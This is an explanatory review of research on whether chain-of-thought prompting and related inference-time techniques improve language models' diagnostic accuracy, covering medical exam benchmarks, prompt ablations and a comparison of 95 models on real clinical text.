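# Do chain-of-thought prompting, self-consistency and tool use improve diagnostic reasoning in language models?

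## Diagnosis as a chain of inferences, and how models are tested on it

Diagnosis means inferring which condition explains a patient's symptoms, examination and test results. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can attempt this from a written description of the patient, and since 2022 researchers have looked for ways to improve their diagnoses without retraining them. Chain-of-thought prompting instructs a model, or shows it by example, to write intermediate steps before its answer. Self-consistency samples several pieces of written reasoning for one question and returns the most common final answer. Tool use lets the model call external tools, such as a search engine, a calculator or a record system. These are all inference-time techniques, which change how people use a trained model but not its weights (the numbers it learned in training). The usual baseline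 is direct answering, in which the model answers without written reasoning.

How much chain-of-thought prompting, self-consistency and tool use can help depends on how many inferences a case requires. Some medical questions require only one, but diagnosing a patient with an unexplained illness may require a dozen, with new information arriving between them.

### The steps of a diagnosis

A patient comes to an emergency department short of breath. The physician gathers findings, such as when the trouble started, what the lungs sound like and how fast the heart is beating. The physician then forms a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings. The list might include pneumonia, asthma, heart failure and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the arteries of the lung). The physician next chooses a test, ideally one whose result would reorder the list. After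 seeing the result, the physician revises the list and either orders another test or commits to a diagnosis and treats it.

Real clinicians reason in a less orderly way than a chain of inferences suggests. *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews several psychological accounts of how they diagnose. One separates fast, intuitive recognition from slow analysis. In another, clinicians rely on "illness scripts", which are remembered patterns of how a disease usually looks. In a third, they form hypotheses and test them. In all of these accounts, the clinician starts from an impression and refines it as information comes in.

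Revision is the step that arithmetic describes best. Suppose the physician puts the chance of a clot at 15% before testing, and has a blood test with 95% sensitivity (it flags 95% of people who have a clot) and 45% specificity (it clears 45% of people who don't). These figures are assumed, for illustration. Among 2,000 such patients, 300 have a clot, and the test flags 285 of them and misses 15. Of the 1,700 without a clot it clears 765 and wrongly flags 935. So 780 people get a negative result and 15 of them have a clot, while 1,220 get a positive result and 285 of them do. Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly:

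$$P(\text{clot}\mid\text{negative}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.15}{0.05 \times 0.15 + 0.45 \times 0.85} \approx 2\%$$

$$P(\text{clot}\mid\text{positive}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.15}{0.95 \times 0.15 + 0.55 \times 0.85} \approx 23\%$$

A negative result nearly rules the clot out, but a positive one raises the estimate only slightly, to 23%, so anyone who read it as confirmation would be wrong about three times in four. That 23% is the starting point for the next test, probably a scan, so a mistake here carries forward. If a diagnosis took five steps, each right 90% of the time and with independent errors, all five would be right only 59% of the time. Good diagnosticians do better partly by noticing when an earlier step has gone wrong.

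### How a language model produces an answer

A language model receives a prompt (the question plus any instructions) and computes a probability for every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats, so whatever it has already written, including any reasoning, affects what it writes next. Picking at random according to those probabilities is called sampling, and it means the same model can name different conditions for the same patient on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the more likely tokens. In effect, a temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. If the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 60% and 30%, the odds between them are two to one at temperature 1 and four to one at temperature 0.5. Near zero, the model almost always picks the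 most likely token. Thapa and colleagues used 0.9 where they wanted varied answers and 0.2 elsewhere.

### Five kinds of test

Medical exam questions are the oldest and least expensive way to test a model. MedQA uses questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), and MedMCQA uses questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Both are multiple-choice and mix recall with inference. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020), the paper that introduced MedQA, distinguishes questions about a single piece of knowledge from questions about a patient case, which usually take several steps to answer. *MedMCQA* (2022) lists more types, including facts, definitions, comparison, calculation and diagnosis.

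Thapa and colleagues trained a small classifier on questions that experts had labelled as mainly knowledge or mainly reasoning, then ran it on 11 sets of questions. It classed only 32.8% of the 12,609 questions as mainly reasoning.

| Question set | Questions | Mainly reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Medbullets (four options) | 308 | 97.7% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 68.3% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 65.4% |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 8.5% |
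| PubMedQA | 1,000 | 4.2% |

These shares are rough estimates. The classifier matched the expert labels on 81% of held-out questions, while a second expert matched them on 79% and a crude rule based only on word count matched them on 72%. But labelling errors can't plausibly explain the gap between MedQA and MedMCQA, so a gain on MedMCQA is mostly evidence about recall.

A short vignette is a one-paragraph description of a patient with a single question. Medbullets and MedXpertQA consist largely of these, as does much of MedQA, so short vignettes overlap with exam questions. Thapa and colleagues print one about a mechanic who becomes breathless while repairing a tractor and is sweating and wheezing, with contracted pupils. To choose the treatment, a reader has to see that the signs together suggest a poison acting on the nerves, connect the tractor with pesticide, and recall the antidote.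 This is a short chain of inferences, and the writer of the vignette has already selected the findings that matter.

Published hard cases are longer, such as the *New England Journal of Medicine* case records, in which an expert reasons through a difficult patient before the diagnosis is revealed. A model usually has to produce its own differential, with no options to choose from, which takes several inferences and often knowledge of rare diseases. Scoring these answers takes judgement, and two studies with different scoring rules could report very different accuracies for identical answers. Epocrates, a medical reference service, summarises a 2026 study in *Science* that ran OpenAI's o1 model on 143 of these case records. The model listed the correct diagnosis first in 52% of them and somewhere in its differential in 78.3%, and the figure rose to 97.9% when near misses counted.

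Staff write real health records in a hurry, for other staff, and nobody edits them to pick out the relevant facts. The decisive finding may be buried in pages of normal results and copied text, so the model has to find what is relevant before it can reason about it. *BRIDGE*, a benchmark of real clinical text, covers 14 specialties, seven types of document and six stages of care. Many tasks that use clinical text, such as summarising a note, require careful reading more than diagnosis, so their results do not necessarily measure diagnostic reasoning.

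In interactive cases, the model starts with little information and must request the rest. In AgentClinic, for example, the model plays a doctor consulting with a simulated patient, and in SDBench it must ask questions and order tests. Only this kind of test covers every step from gathering findings to committing to a diagnosis, because in the other four kinds someone else has already decided what to ask and measure.

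### What counts as an improvement

To find out whether a technique works, researchers need to run the same model on the same cases with and without the technique, and hold everything else fixed. If a new model with chain-of-thought prompting beats an old one without it, the improvement could come from the new model, the prompting or both. Beating physicians may show that a system is good, but not that the technique made it good.

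The comparison should also be paired, case by case. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 cases right by direct answering and 76 with some technique, because ten cases went from wrong to right and four went from right to wrong. Only those 14 cases carry information about the difference, and if the technique had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time. With 1,000 cases and the same proportions (100 against 40), chance is no longer a plausible explanation, but many medical studies have fewer than 100 cases.

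Even the order of the options can produce a difference of this size. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran models three times on M-ARC, a set of 100 questions designed to detect inflexible reasoning, as part of *Medmarks*, a large suite of medical benchmarks. The best and worst scores of xAI's Grok 4 were 11 points apart when the options were shuffled between runs, and two points apart when the order was fixed. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the gaps were five and three points. A five-point gain from a new prompt, measured once on a set like this, could easily be due to chance.

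### Why exam scores no longer separate the leading systems

Language models scored about 60% on US licensing questions in late 2022, and scores later rose to 86% and then to 97% with OpenAI's GPT-5, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*. That article covered a claim by OpenEvidence, which makes a medical search engine for clinicians, to a perfect score on the licensing exam itself. In September 2026 the company also reported a perfect score on MedQA. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reported that the company's new model, Darwin, was the first to reach 100% on that benchmark.

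The rival models scored nearly as high. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reports scores on the 660 questions of 99.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 99.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and 99.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which works out to two, five and six wrong answers. A prompting technique that corrected all six of GPT-5.6 Sol's errors would raise its score by less than one percentage point. With so few errors, the test can't distinguish a useful technique from a useless one, and it doesn't show whether a technique would help on harder cases.

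Models can still improve on other question sets. Stanford AIMS's *MedHELM MedQA*, an entry in a database of test results, lists MedQA as saturated, but its *MedHELM MedMCQA* lists the Indian questions as not yet saturated. Darwin scored 72.8% on MedXpertQA, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. Small models still make many mistakes on MedQA, so it remains useful for testing them.

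A second problem with exam questions is that models may have already seen them, because the questions and answers circulate online and developers train models on text from the web. Thapa and colleagues found questions from MedXpertQA and another benchmark in the training data for MedReason, a medical model, and questions from PubMedQA in the training data for another, m1. They removed the overlaps they knew of and retrained the models before comparing them. When a 2026 paper in *Nature Medicine* found that general-purpose models beat specialist medical tools on popular benchmarks, the company OpenEvidence replied that these competitors had already seen the questions and answers. Kucharski describes the dispute in *Benchmark bickering*.

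Test questions that appear in a model's training data inflate its score. Their effect on a comparison between techniques is harder to predict, and testing the techniques on the same cases doesn't remove it. A model that has memorized an answer will give it with or without written reasoning, so written reasoning appears not to help. But if writing out steps helps the model reproduce an explanation from its training data, the technique looks better than it would on a new patient.

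Even if the questions had no flaws, exam results would be weak evidence of how well a model would do clinical work. Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* compares relying on exam results to judging a driver by a written test on traffic rules.

### The Medmarks suite

Medmarks, which appeared in May 2026, is one attempt to get past the saturated exams. It combines 30 openly available benchmarks, and Warner and colleagues used it to evaluate 61 models in 71 configurations. One part, Medmarks-V, has tasks with a checkable answer, mostly multiple-choice questions but also medical calculations. The other, Medmarks-OE, has open-ended tasks, including diagnosis from published case reports, simulated consultations and work in a mock record system. Eight of the 30 benchmarks have separate training questions, so developers can also use them to train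 models.

Models sometimes chose the right option but lost the mark because they formatted it wrongly, and even GPT-5.1 occasionally wrote a paragraph when told to give a short answer. Warner and colleagues therefore wrote a grader that accepts the letter, the text of the option or both. This matters for any test of chain-of-thought prompting, because a strict grader has more ways to misread a long answer. For most open-ended tasks, two other language models judge the answers. They also use their own knowledge, and some newer models have enough of it to correct a poor reference answer.

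The headline number is a win rate. On each benchmark *d*, a model earns 1 for every rival it outscores, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and the average of these is its win rate on that benchmark, WR. The suite then averages across benchmarks, weighting each by the logarithm of its number of questions, *N*:

$$\text{mean win rate}(m) = \frac{\sum_d \log(N_d)\, \text{WR}_d(m)}{\sum_d \log(N_d)}$$

The logarithmic weighting keeps the large question sets from dominating the result. HEAD-QA v2, with 12,800 questions, counts about twice as much as M-ARC, with 100. A win rate only shows how a model compares with the others tested, not what share of patients it would diagnose correctly.

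The two parts of the suite rank models differently. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first of the 12 models tested on the checkable tasks, with a win rate of 0.66, but eighth on the open-ended ones, with 0.47. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came fifth on the checkable tasks and first on the open-ended ones. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the difference in rankings suggests that a gain on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to open cases.

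Medmarks is text-only, and Warner and colleagues acknowledge that it relies heavily on questions answered in a single turn. Because it uses only open data, it also excludes benchmarks built on MIMIC, a large collection of hospital records that researchers need permission to use. It mostly compares models with one another. The suite added an instruction to think step by step where a benchmark's own prompt left the answer format open, but it has no matched runs with direct answering. The closest it comes to testing models with and without step-by-step reasoning is by including several reasoning models, which are trained to write long reasoning unprompted, alongside their ordinary versions. It also runs two reasoning models at three levels of effort.

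## Chain-of-thought prompting on exam questions and written cases

Several research groups have tested the same model on the same medical questions with and without step-by-step reasoning, a comparison that Medmarks lacks. The results are weaker than the technique's reputation suggests. Chain-of-thought prompting helped GPT-4 on US licensing questions in 2023. It made no difference to two earlier models on the same questions, and it lowered scores on question sets that mostly test recall.

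### What the technique is

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps, in ordinary language, that lead to the final output. The prompt contains a few worked examples, each with a question, the reasoning and the answer. The new question comes last, and the model follows the pattern by writing out its reasoning before it answers. With eight such examples, OpenAI's largest GPT-3 model and Google's largest PaLM model more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems.

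A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the technique can work without examples. Adding "Let's think step by step" after the question raised the GSM8K score of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, from 10.4% to 40.7%. This "zero-shot" form takes two prompts. The first produces the reasoning. The second repeats the question and the reasoning, then adds a phrase for the model to complete, such as "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is". This makes the model choose an option even if its reasoning stopped before reaching one.

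*Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* (Savage, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) includes the case of an 80-year-old woman who becomes breathless and drowsy shortly after surgery to repair a broken hip. Her oxygen saturation is 81%, and tiny red spots called petechiae appear on her chest. A model answering directly would write only "fat embolism". With chain-of-thought prompting, it would first write that she has just had surgery on a large bone, has petechiae and newly needs oxygen, and then conclude that fat has probably escaped from the bone marrow into her blood. The answer is the same either way in this case, so chain-of-thought prompting raises accuracy only if writing down the findings leads to a better answer in other cases.

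### Why writing the steps might help

One argument for chain-of-thought prompting is that it gives the model more computation before it answers. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so when it answers directly, it has to make all its inferences about the patient before the first word of the diagnosis. If it writes 200 tokens of reasoning first, it gets 200 more rounds of computation, and each round can use the text from the rounds before. To test whether the extra rounds are enough by themselves, Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots instead of reasoning. Scores were about the same as with direct answering.

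So the content of the steps seems to matter. Once the model has written "petechiae after bone surgery", that combination can influence every later token. Wei and colleagues also tried putting the reasoning after the answer, too late to affect it, and this gave no improvement either. Both experiments used arithmetic problems, in which every step has a definite result, so the findings may not apply to diagnosis.

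Written steps can also expose errors, because they give a physician more to check than the diagnosis alone. Savage and colleagues examined 100 explanations by GPT-4 and found false logic in 65% of those with a wrong answer and 18% of those with a right one. A visible flaw is therefore a useful warning, though about a third of the wrong answers came without one. Exposing a flaw also doesn't raise the model's own score unless the model detects and corrects it.

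All of this assumes that the question needs several steps and that the model gets most of them right. On the easiest word problems, which take a single step, Wei and colleagues found tiny gains or losses. Models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than when they answered directly. Kojima and colleagues found that the zero-shot form did not help on commonsense questions either, and on one set InstructGPT's accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. Many medical exam questions are closer to these than to arithmetic, because the answer depends on one remembered fact.

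### What else a prompt can change

Chain-of-thought prompts for medical questions often include other material that can raise scores without reasoning. Few-shot prompting puts solved examples before the question. Examples with only questions and answers show the model what kind of answer to give but not how to reach it. A prompt can also supply information, such as a treatment guideline or the kind of clinic the patient came to.

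A prompt with worked examples of reasoning gives the model both examples and reasoning, so the fair baseline is the same examples with the reasoning removed. When Savage and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, their chain-of-thought prompt included two solved cases and the other prompt had none. The model diagnosed 46% of cases correctly with chain-of-thought prompting and 31% without it, but the difference of 15 percentage points could come from the reasoning, the examples or both.

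### The first medical results

Two studies from 2022 used fairer baselines. In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) tested InstructGPT with and without chain-of-thought prompting, giving it no examples in either condition. They averaged the results across five step-by-step instructions, including "Let's think step by step like a medical expert". *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), which introduced Google's medical model Med-PaLM, tested Flan-PaLM, the general model it was built on, with solved examples in both conditions.

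| Model and prompt | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, direct answering | 46.0% | 44.0% | 73.2% |
| InstructGPT, chain of thought | 46.1% | 40.4% | 59.9% |
| Flan-PaLM, direct answering | 60.3% | 56.5% | 79.0% |
| Flan-PaLM, chain of thought | 60.3% | 53.6% | 77.2% |

For both models, chain-of-thought prompting made no difference on MedQA, where most questions mainly test reasoning, and lowered scores on MedMCQA and PubMedQA, where few questions do. MedMCQA questions are also much shorter, averaging 13 words against 117 for MedQA by Liévin and colleagues' count, so they contain few findings to spell out.

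A physician on the team then read 50 of InstructGPT's reasoning traces on licensing questions. Of the 34 that led to wrong answers, 29 contained a faulty reasoning step and 25 showed wrong or missing knowledge. But 20 of the 34 also contained at least one correct step, and nearly half never narrowed the options down to one. In those cases, the model seemed to default to certain letters. With chain-of-thought prompting it chose A and D too often, and Liévin and colleagues suspect that it favored A because the reasoning tended to start with that option.

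### Medprompt

A year later, chain-of-thought prompting did produce a gain when combined with other techniques. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) used the combination, called Medprompt, to raise GPT-4's MedQA score to 90.2%, from 81.4% with five ordinary examples.

Medprompt starts with a set of training questions whose answers are known. GPT-4 writes reasoning for each one, and the program keeps only the reasoning that ends in the right answer. For each new question, the program finds the five training questions closest in meaning and puts them in the prompt with their reasoning. In the last step, option-shuffle voting, GPT-4 answers the new question five times with the options in a different order each time, and the program returns the most common answer.

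Nori and colleagues ran an ablation study, adding the parts one at a time to measure what each contributed. Chain-of-thought reasoning added 3.4 percentage points, and few-shot examples and voting added 2.2 each. Choosing similar examples instead of fixed ones probably added about one point. GPT-4 already scored 86.9% with five fixed examples, self-written reasoning and no voting. Voting accounts for about two-thirds of the 3.3 points that the full method added to that score.

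The gain from reasoning amounts to about 43 of the 1,273 questions and is the best early evidence that chain-of-thought prompting can help with medical questions. Its exact size is less certain because the techniques overlap. If voting fixes some of the same mistakes as reasoning, the gain is attributed to whichever was added first. Nori and colleagues chose the order, roughly from simple to complex, and describe the contributions as approximations. Overfitting is less of a concern, because they held out a fifth of the questions in each of their nine question sets until the end, and the average score on these was slightly higher than on the rest (91.3% against 90.6%).

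GPT-4 scored 83.8% when clinical experts wrote the example reasoning, 3.1 points lower than when it used its own. GPT-4's explanations were longer than the experts' and broke the reasoning into finer steps. The choice between these two chain-of-thought prompts made almost as much difference as chain-of-thought reasoning did in the ablation, so a result for one such prompt may not hold for another.

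### Prompts modelled on clinicians' reasoning

Prompting a model to reason the way physicians are trained to might help more than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. Savage and colleagues tested this on 518 diagnosis questions from MedQA, after removing the answer options so that the model had to name the disease itself. They compared an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt with four alternatives. In the first, they instructed the model to list a differential diagnosis and then narrow it. In the intuitive prompt, they instructed it to match findings to the diseases they usually go with, in the analytic prompt to reason from what was going wrong in the body, and in the Bayesian prompt to update a probability with each finding. All five prompts used the same two solved cases, with the reasoning rewritten in each style.

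| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 46% | 76% |
| Intuitive | 48% | 77% |
| Analytic | 40% | 78% |
| Differential diagnosis | 38% | 78% |
| Bayesian | 42% | 72% |

GPT-3.5 did clearly worse when it was told to reason from physiology or build a differential diagnosis. For GPT-4, none of the differences was statistically significant. GPT-4 also did no better with the differential-diagnosis prompt on 300 of the harder *New England Journal of Medicine* case records, scoring 34% with it and 38% with the ordinary prompt. While developing the prompts, Savage and colleagues had noticed that GPT-3.5 did better when they asked for steps without specifying them.

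They suggest three possible reasons why GPT-4 gained nothing. It may not reach diagnoses the way physicians do, it may choose an answer first and then write it up in the requested style, or the short vignettes may contain no more information to extract. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also has no direct-answering run for GPT-4, so it compares styles of written reasoning but doesn't test whether written reasoning improves on answering directly.

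The solved cases in the Bayesian prompt used made-up probabilities. One ended by giving a 55% chance of myocardial infarction (a heart attack), then concluded that the patient had Dressler syndrome, an inflammation around the heart that can follow a heart attack. A model that imitates these cases copies the form of Bayes' rule without doing the calculation, so the low scores are weak evidence about whether real Bayesian updating would help.

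Sonoda, Kurokawa and colleagues (2024), in *Structured clinical reasoning prompt enhances LLM's diagnostic capabilities*, had more success with the simpler idea of organising the information before diagnosing. They gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet the text of 322 quiz cases from the journal *Radiology*. With an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, the model got 56.5% right. With a two-step prompt, it first summarised the case under headings such as past history, symptoms, laboratory results and imaging findings, then reasoned from both the summary and the original text, and got 60.6% right. The gain disappeared when the model saw only its own summary (56.2%).

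One patient had a recurrent rash, fever and midbrain abnormalities. An earlier doctor had diagnosed the rash as acute neutrophilic dermatosis (Sweet's syndrome). With the ordinary prompt, the model took it for a different rash and diagnosed neuro-Behçet's disease. When it organised the findings first, the model connected the rash to the brain lesions and correctly diagnosed neuro-Sweet disease. It ranked Behçet's second because the patient had no mouth or genital ulcers.

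The overall evidence is weaker than that example suggests. The two-step prompt corrected the diagnosis in 27 cases but introduced an error in 14. Sonoda and colleagues report a p-value of 0.042, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but an exact test on the same counts gives about 0.06. The evidence is stronger that the prompt helps place the correct diagnosis in the top three, which it did in 18 more cases while losing it in five.

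### When a hint works as well as reasoning

Some of the same radiologists found a larger gain without asking for any reasoning. In *"This Is a Quiz" Premise Input*, Asari, Kurokawa and colleagues (2024) gave two models 150 quiz cases from the *American Journal of Neuroradiology* and asked for the three most likely diagnoses. In one condition, they also told the models that the cases were quizzes for specialists, meant to teach rare diseases, and that "common diseases are less likely to be asked". With this addition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first diagnosis was right in 48.0% of cases, up from 41.3%. GPT-4o went from 22.0% to 26.7%, which could be chance, although its top-three accuracy improved more clearly.

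In terms of Bayes' rule, the extra sentences change the starting probabilities, so a rare disease that would be a poor first guess in a hospital becomes a good one in a quiz. But they didn't help in every case. For one patient, both models had included a common condition, loss of blood supply to the optic nerve around the time of surgery, among their diagnoses, but got the case wrong when the sentences were added. On ordinary patients, the same sentences would push a model towards diseases that the patients almost certainly don't have.

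This makes it harder to attribute the gain from any elaborate prompt to reasoning. Even Sonoda and colleagues' two-step prompt gives the model a small hint by calling it an experienced diagnostic radiologist, while the baseline prompt mentions only a hypothetical physician. Part of the four-point improvement could come from that phrase, which suggests that the case is one for a specialist. A cleaner test would use the same description in both conditions.

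### Photographs and histories of mouth lesions

Exam questions and journal quizzes have tidy descriptions and, often, published answers. In *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis*, Hassanein, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) instead collected 300 new cases from three Egyptian university clinics, each with a photograph, a short history and a biopsy result. They gave the cases to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to two specialists in oral medicine.

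| Method | First diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis in top three |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 61% | 76% |
| Chain of thought | 55% | 82% |
| Direct answering | 49% | 70% |
| Self-reflection (answer, criticise, revise) | 49% | 73% |

Hassanein and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the four methods on either measure. The six-point gap between chain-of-thought prompting and direct answering is hard to interpret. In their paired comparison, the two prompts differed in correctness on only six cases, with chain of thought right on four and direct answering right on two. That is a net gain of two cases, but a six-point gap across 300 cases would be a net gain of 18. Two cases would be six points of about 33, so the statistical tests appear to rest on far fewer cases than the study collected. If the same proportions held across all 300, the split would be 36 to 18,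 which chance would produce only about 2% of the time. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the prompts perform equally well.

The prompts don't match the usual definitions. The chain-of-thought prompt told the model to reason silently and output only its diagnoses. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model, so it probably reasoned in the direct condition too. Chain-of-thought prompting produced more correct first diagnoses only on the easiest cases, where the score rose from 43% to 68%. Scores on the medium and hard cases were the same with both prompts. If the benefit came from a long chain of inferences, the hard cases should have gained the most.

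### A medical model that did worse

The most striking negative result comes from Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*. They tested MedGemma, a family of medical models from Google, on 4,183 MedMCQA questions. The version with four billion parameters scored 47.6% with direct answering and 41.9% with chain-of-thought prompting. Reasoning turned 750 right answers into wrong ones and repaired only 512, a difference far too large to be chance. (These counts don't fit the headline scores, because together with the 1,511 questions that both prompts got right they imply 54.1% and 48.4%. The gap is 5.7 points either way.)

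Some of the new errors would be dangerous. One question concerned organophosphate poisoning, the pesticide poisoning in the tractor mechanic's vignette. In its reasoning, MedGemma correctly identified the poison and named atropine as the antidote, but then chose neostigmine, which blocks the same enzyme as the poison and would make the patient worse. In another case, it correctly described colchicine as a treatment for acute gout, then discussed side effects and finally chose allopurinol, a drug for preventing later attacks.

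Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that longer reasoning gave the model more chances to go wrong. In a sample of 200 answers that reasoning had made wrong, they found that the model contradicted itself in about a quarter and misapplied correct knowledge in about a third. Their conclusion is plausible for a small model on a question set that mostly tests recall, and it agrees with the 2022 results for MedMCQA.

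But they also stopped every output at 256 tokens, or roughly 190 English words, which could have caused part of the loss. In *To Reason or Not to*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the reasoning for another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that accuracy peaked at around 200 to 300 words. A 256-token limit would cut off much reasoning of that length before it reached a conclusion.

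Sadanandan and Behzadan counted an output as wrong if their program couldn't find an answer in it. They point out that this happened in only 2.1% of chain-of-thought outputs and 1.4% of direct ones, too few to explain a 5.7-point loss. However, those figures don't include outputs in which the program recorded a letter that wasn't the model's answer. The program took the first valid letter in the output, and unfinished reasoning can easily contain one.

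That seems to have happened in one of their examples, about a baby with white patches in the mouth that leave a red mark when rubbed. The correct answer is D, candidiasis (thrush). MedGemma started with option A, tuberculosis, noted that it is rare in children, then went on to option B and hit the limit. The recorded answer was A, although nothing in the reasoning favoured it. A was also the recorded answer in the gout case and in a question about the longest cranial nerve. Across the whole question set, chain-of-thought prompting raised the share of A answers from 45.9% to 52.3%, while A was correct only 32.2% of the time.

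A real preference for the first option would produce the same pattern as truncation. InstructGPT showed such a preference under chain-of-thought prompting, even though Liévin and colleagues used a separate prompt to obtain the final letter. Truncation therefore probably explains some of MedGemma's loss of accuracy, but the published figures aren't enough to determine how much. Rerunning the test with a higher output limit and a separate answer prompt would settle the question.

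Two other results from the study also suggest that format matters a great deal for this model. In one, Sadanandan and Behzadan compared the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens A, B, C and D immediately after the question, and took the highest as its answer. This scored 51.8%, better than any prompt they tried (voting across reordered options reached 49.0% on a subset of 1,000 questions). They ran all the direct answers at temperature zero, where a model writes its most likely token, so a clean one-letter answer should have matched the highest probability. The four-point gap between the two methods suggests that direct answering also lost marks to wording or parsing. The 27-billion-parameter MedGemma scored 64.5% when its answers were taken from the probabilities, but the study has no matched test of chain-of-thought prompting on MedMCQA for that model.

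The effect reversed when the prompt included three solved examples. Direct answering fell to 35.7%, because the model chose A for 76% of the questions, while chain-of-thought prompting scored 40.8%. So for the same model on the same questions, written reasoning lowered accuracy by about six points without examples and raised it by about five with them. MedGemma is only one family of models, and a comparison of 95 models on real clinical text is a much broader test.

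### Where the technique helps in general

Evidence from outside medicine helps explain why the gains are so uneven. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), by Sprague and colleagues, combined published comparisons with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain-of-thought prompting gave large gains mainly on mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, several of them medical, it made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. Few diagnostic questions involve one, and the obvious exceptions in medicine are calculations, such as drug doses and risk scores. Even for symbolic problems, the paper found that written reasoning did worse than passing the problem to a program built to solve it.

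The benefit may also be shrinking. Sadanandan and Behzadan report that Meincke and colleagues, in *The decreasing value of chain of thought in prompting*, argue that newer models gain less from the technique and that it now hurts performance on some tasks. One likely reason is that many newer models write out steps without being asked, so the instruction adds little.

Jeon and Kim compared several kinds of chain-of-thought prompt on medical questions, using GPT and Gemini models. Sadanandan and Behzadan cite this paper, under the name Omar, for the finding that improvement depended on the prompt and question set. Medprompt's three-point difference between expert-written and self-written reasoning is another example of results depending on the prompt.

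Zhan and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge first whether a question needed reasoning and to answer directly if it didn't. Compared with reasoning every time, this cut running time by 13% to 45% across four question sets, and accuracy changed little in most tests. On MedMCQA, Qwen wrote 23% fewer tokens and scored 52.7% instead of 52.5%, so most of the reasoning it skipped had not been helping. On MedQA, where more questions need several steps, its score fell from 57.1% to 54.6%.

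## Chain-of-thought prompting on health records and across the stages of a work-up

Those comparisons used exam questions and journal cases, which were prepared for readers. The largest comparison of chain-of-thought prompting with direct answering used real clinical text, and 82 of 95 models scored lower on average with chain-of-thought prompting, but few of the tasks involved diagnosis. Two smaller studies looked at clinical decisions, and in both the effect of an elaborate prompt depended on the decision.

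### Why a clinical note is a different problem

A line in a hospital note might read "67M h/o PE 2019, p/w SOB x3d, CTA neg, plt 88". This means that a 67-year-old man who had a pulmonary embolism in 2019 has come in after three days of shortness of breath. A scan of his lung arteries showed no clot, and his platelet count is low. To use this line, a model has to recognise that "PE" here means pulmonary embolism, not physical examination, that the clot is years old, and that the scan makes a new one unlikely. A full record may contain hundreds of such lines, many of them irrelevant.

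Chain-of-thought prompting might do badly on health records because the model has to restate facts from the note as it reasons, and it can misread any of them. These small chances of error add up, as they do across the steps of a diagnosis, and if the model wrongly writes that the patient has a clot, the rest of its reasoning builds on that mistake. But the prompting might also help, because writing out the relevant facts gathers them in one place. Sonoda and colleagues' radiology prompt seemed to help in this way, although their cases were already tidy.

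Mass General Brigham's *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care* reported that the hospital group's researchers found large gaps between models' performance on exams and on patient text. DeepSeek-R1 scored 92 on licensing questions but 44.2 out of 100 on *BRIDGE*. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the *BRIDGE* score averages several metrics, some of which rarely get near 100 even for good answers.

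### Ninety-five models on clinical text

In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on the 87 tasks in BRIDGE, which cover nine languages. Of these, 68 use health records or clinical case reports, and 19 use online consultations between patients and doctors. Each model did every task twice, once with a prompt that asked for the answer in a fixed format and forbade explanation, and once with a prompt that asked it to work step by step and give a detailed analysis before the result. Neither prompt included solved examples.

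| Model | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.8 | 43.3 | −1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 40.7 | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2 | 42.1 | −2.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.9 | 36.8 | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct (largest gain) | 34.1 | 36.2 | +2.2 |
| BioMistral-7B (largest loss) | 20.4 | 10.8 | −9.6 |

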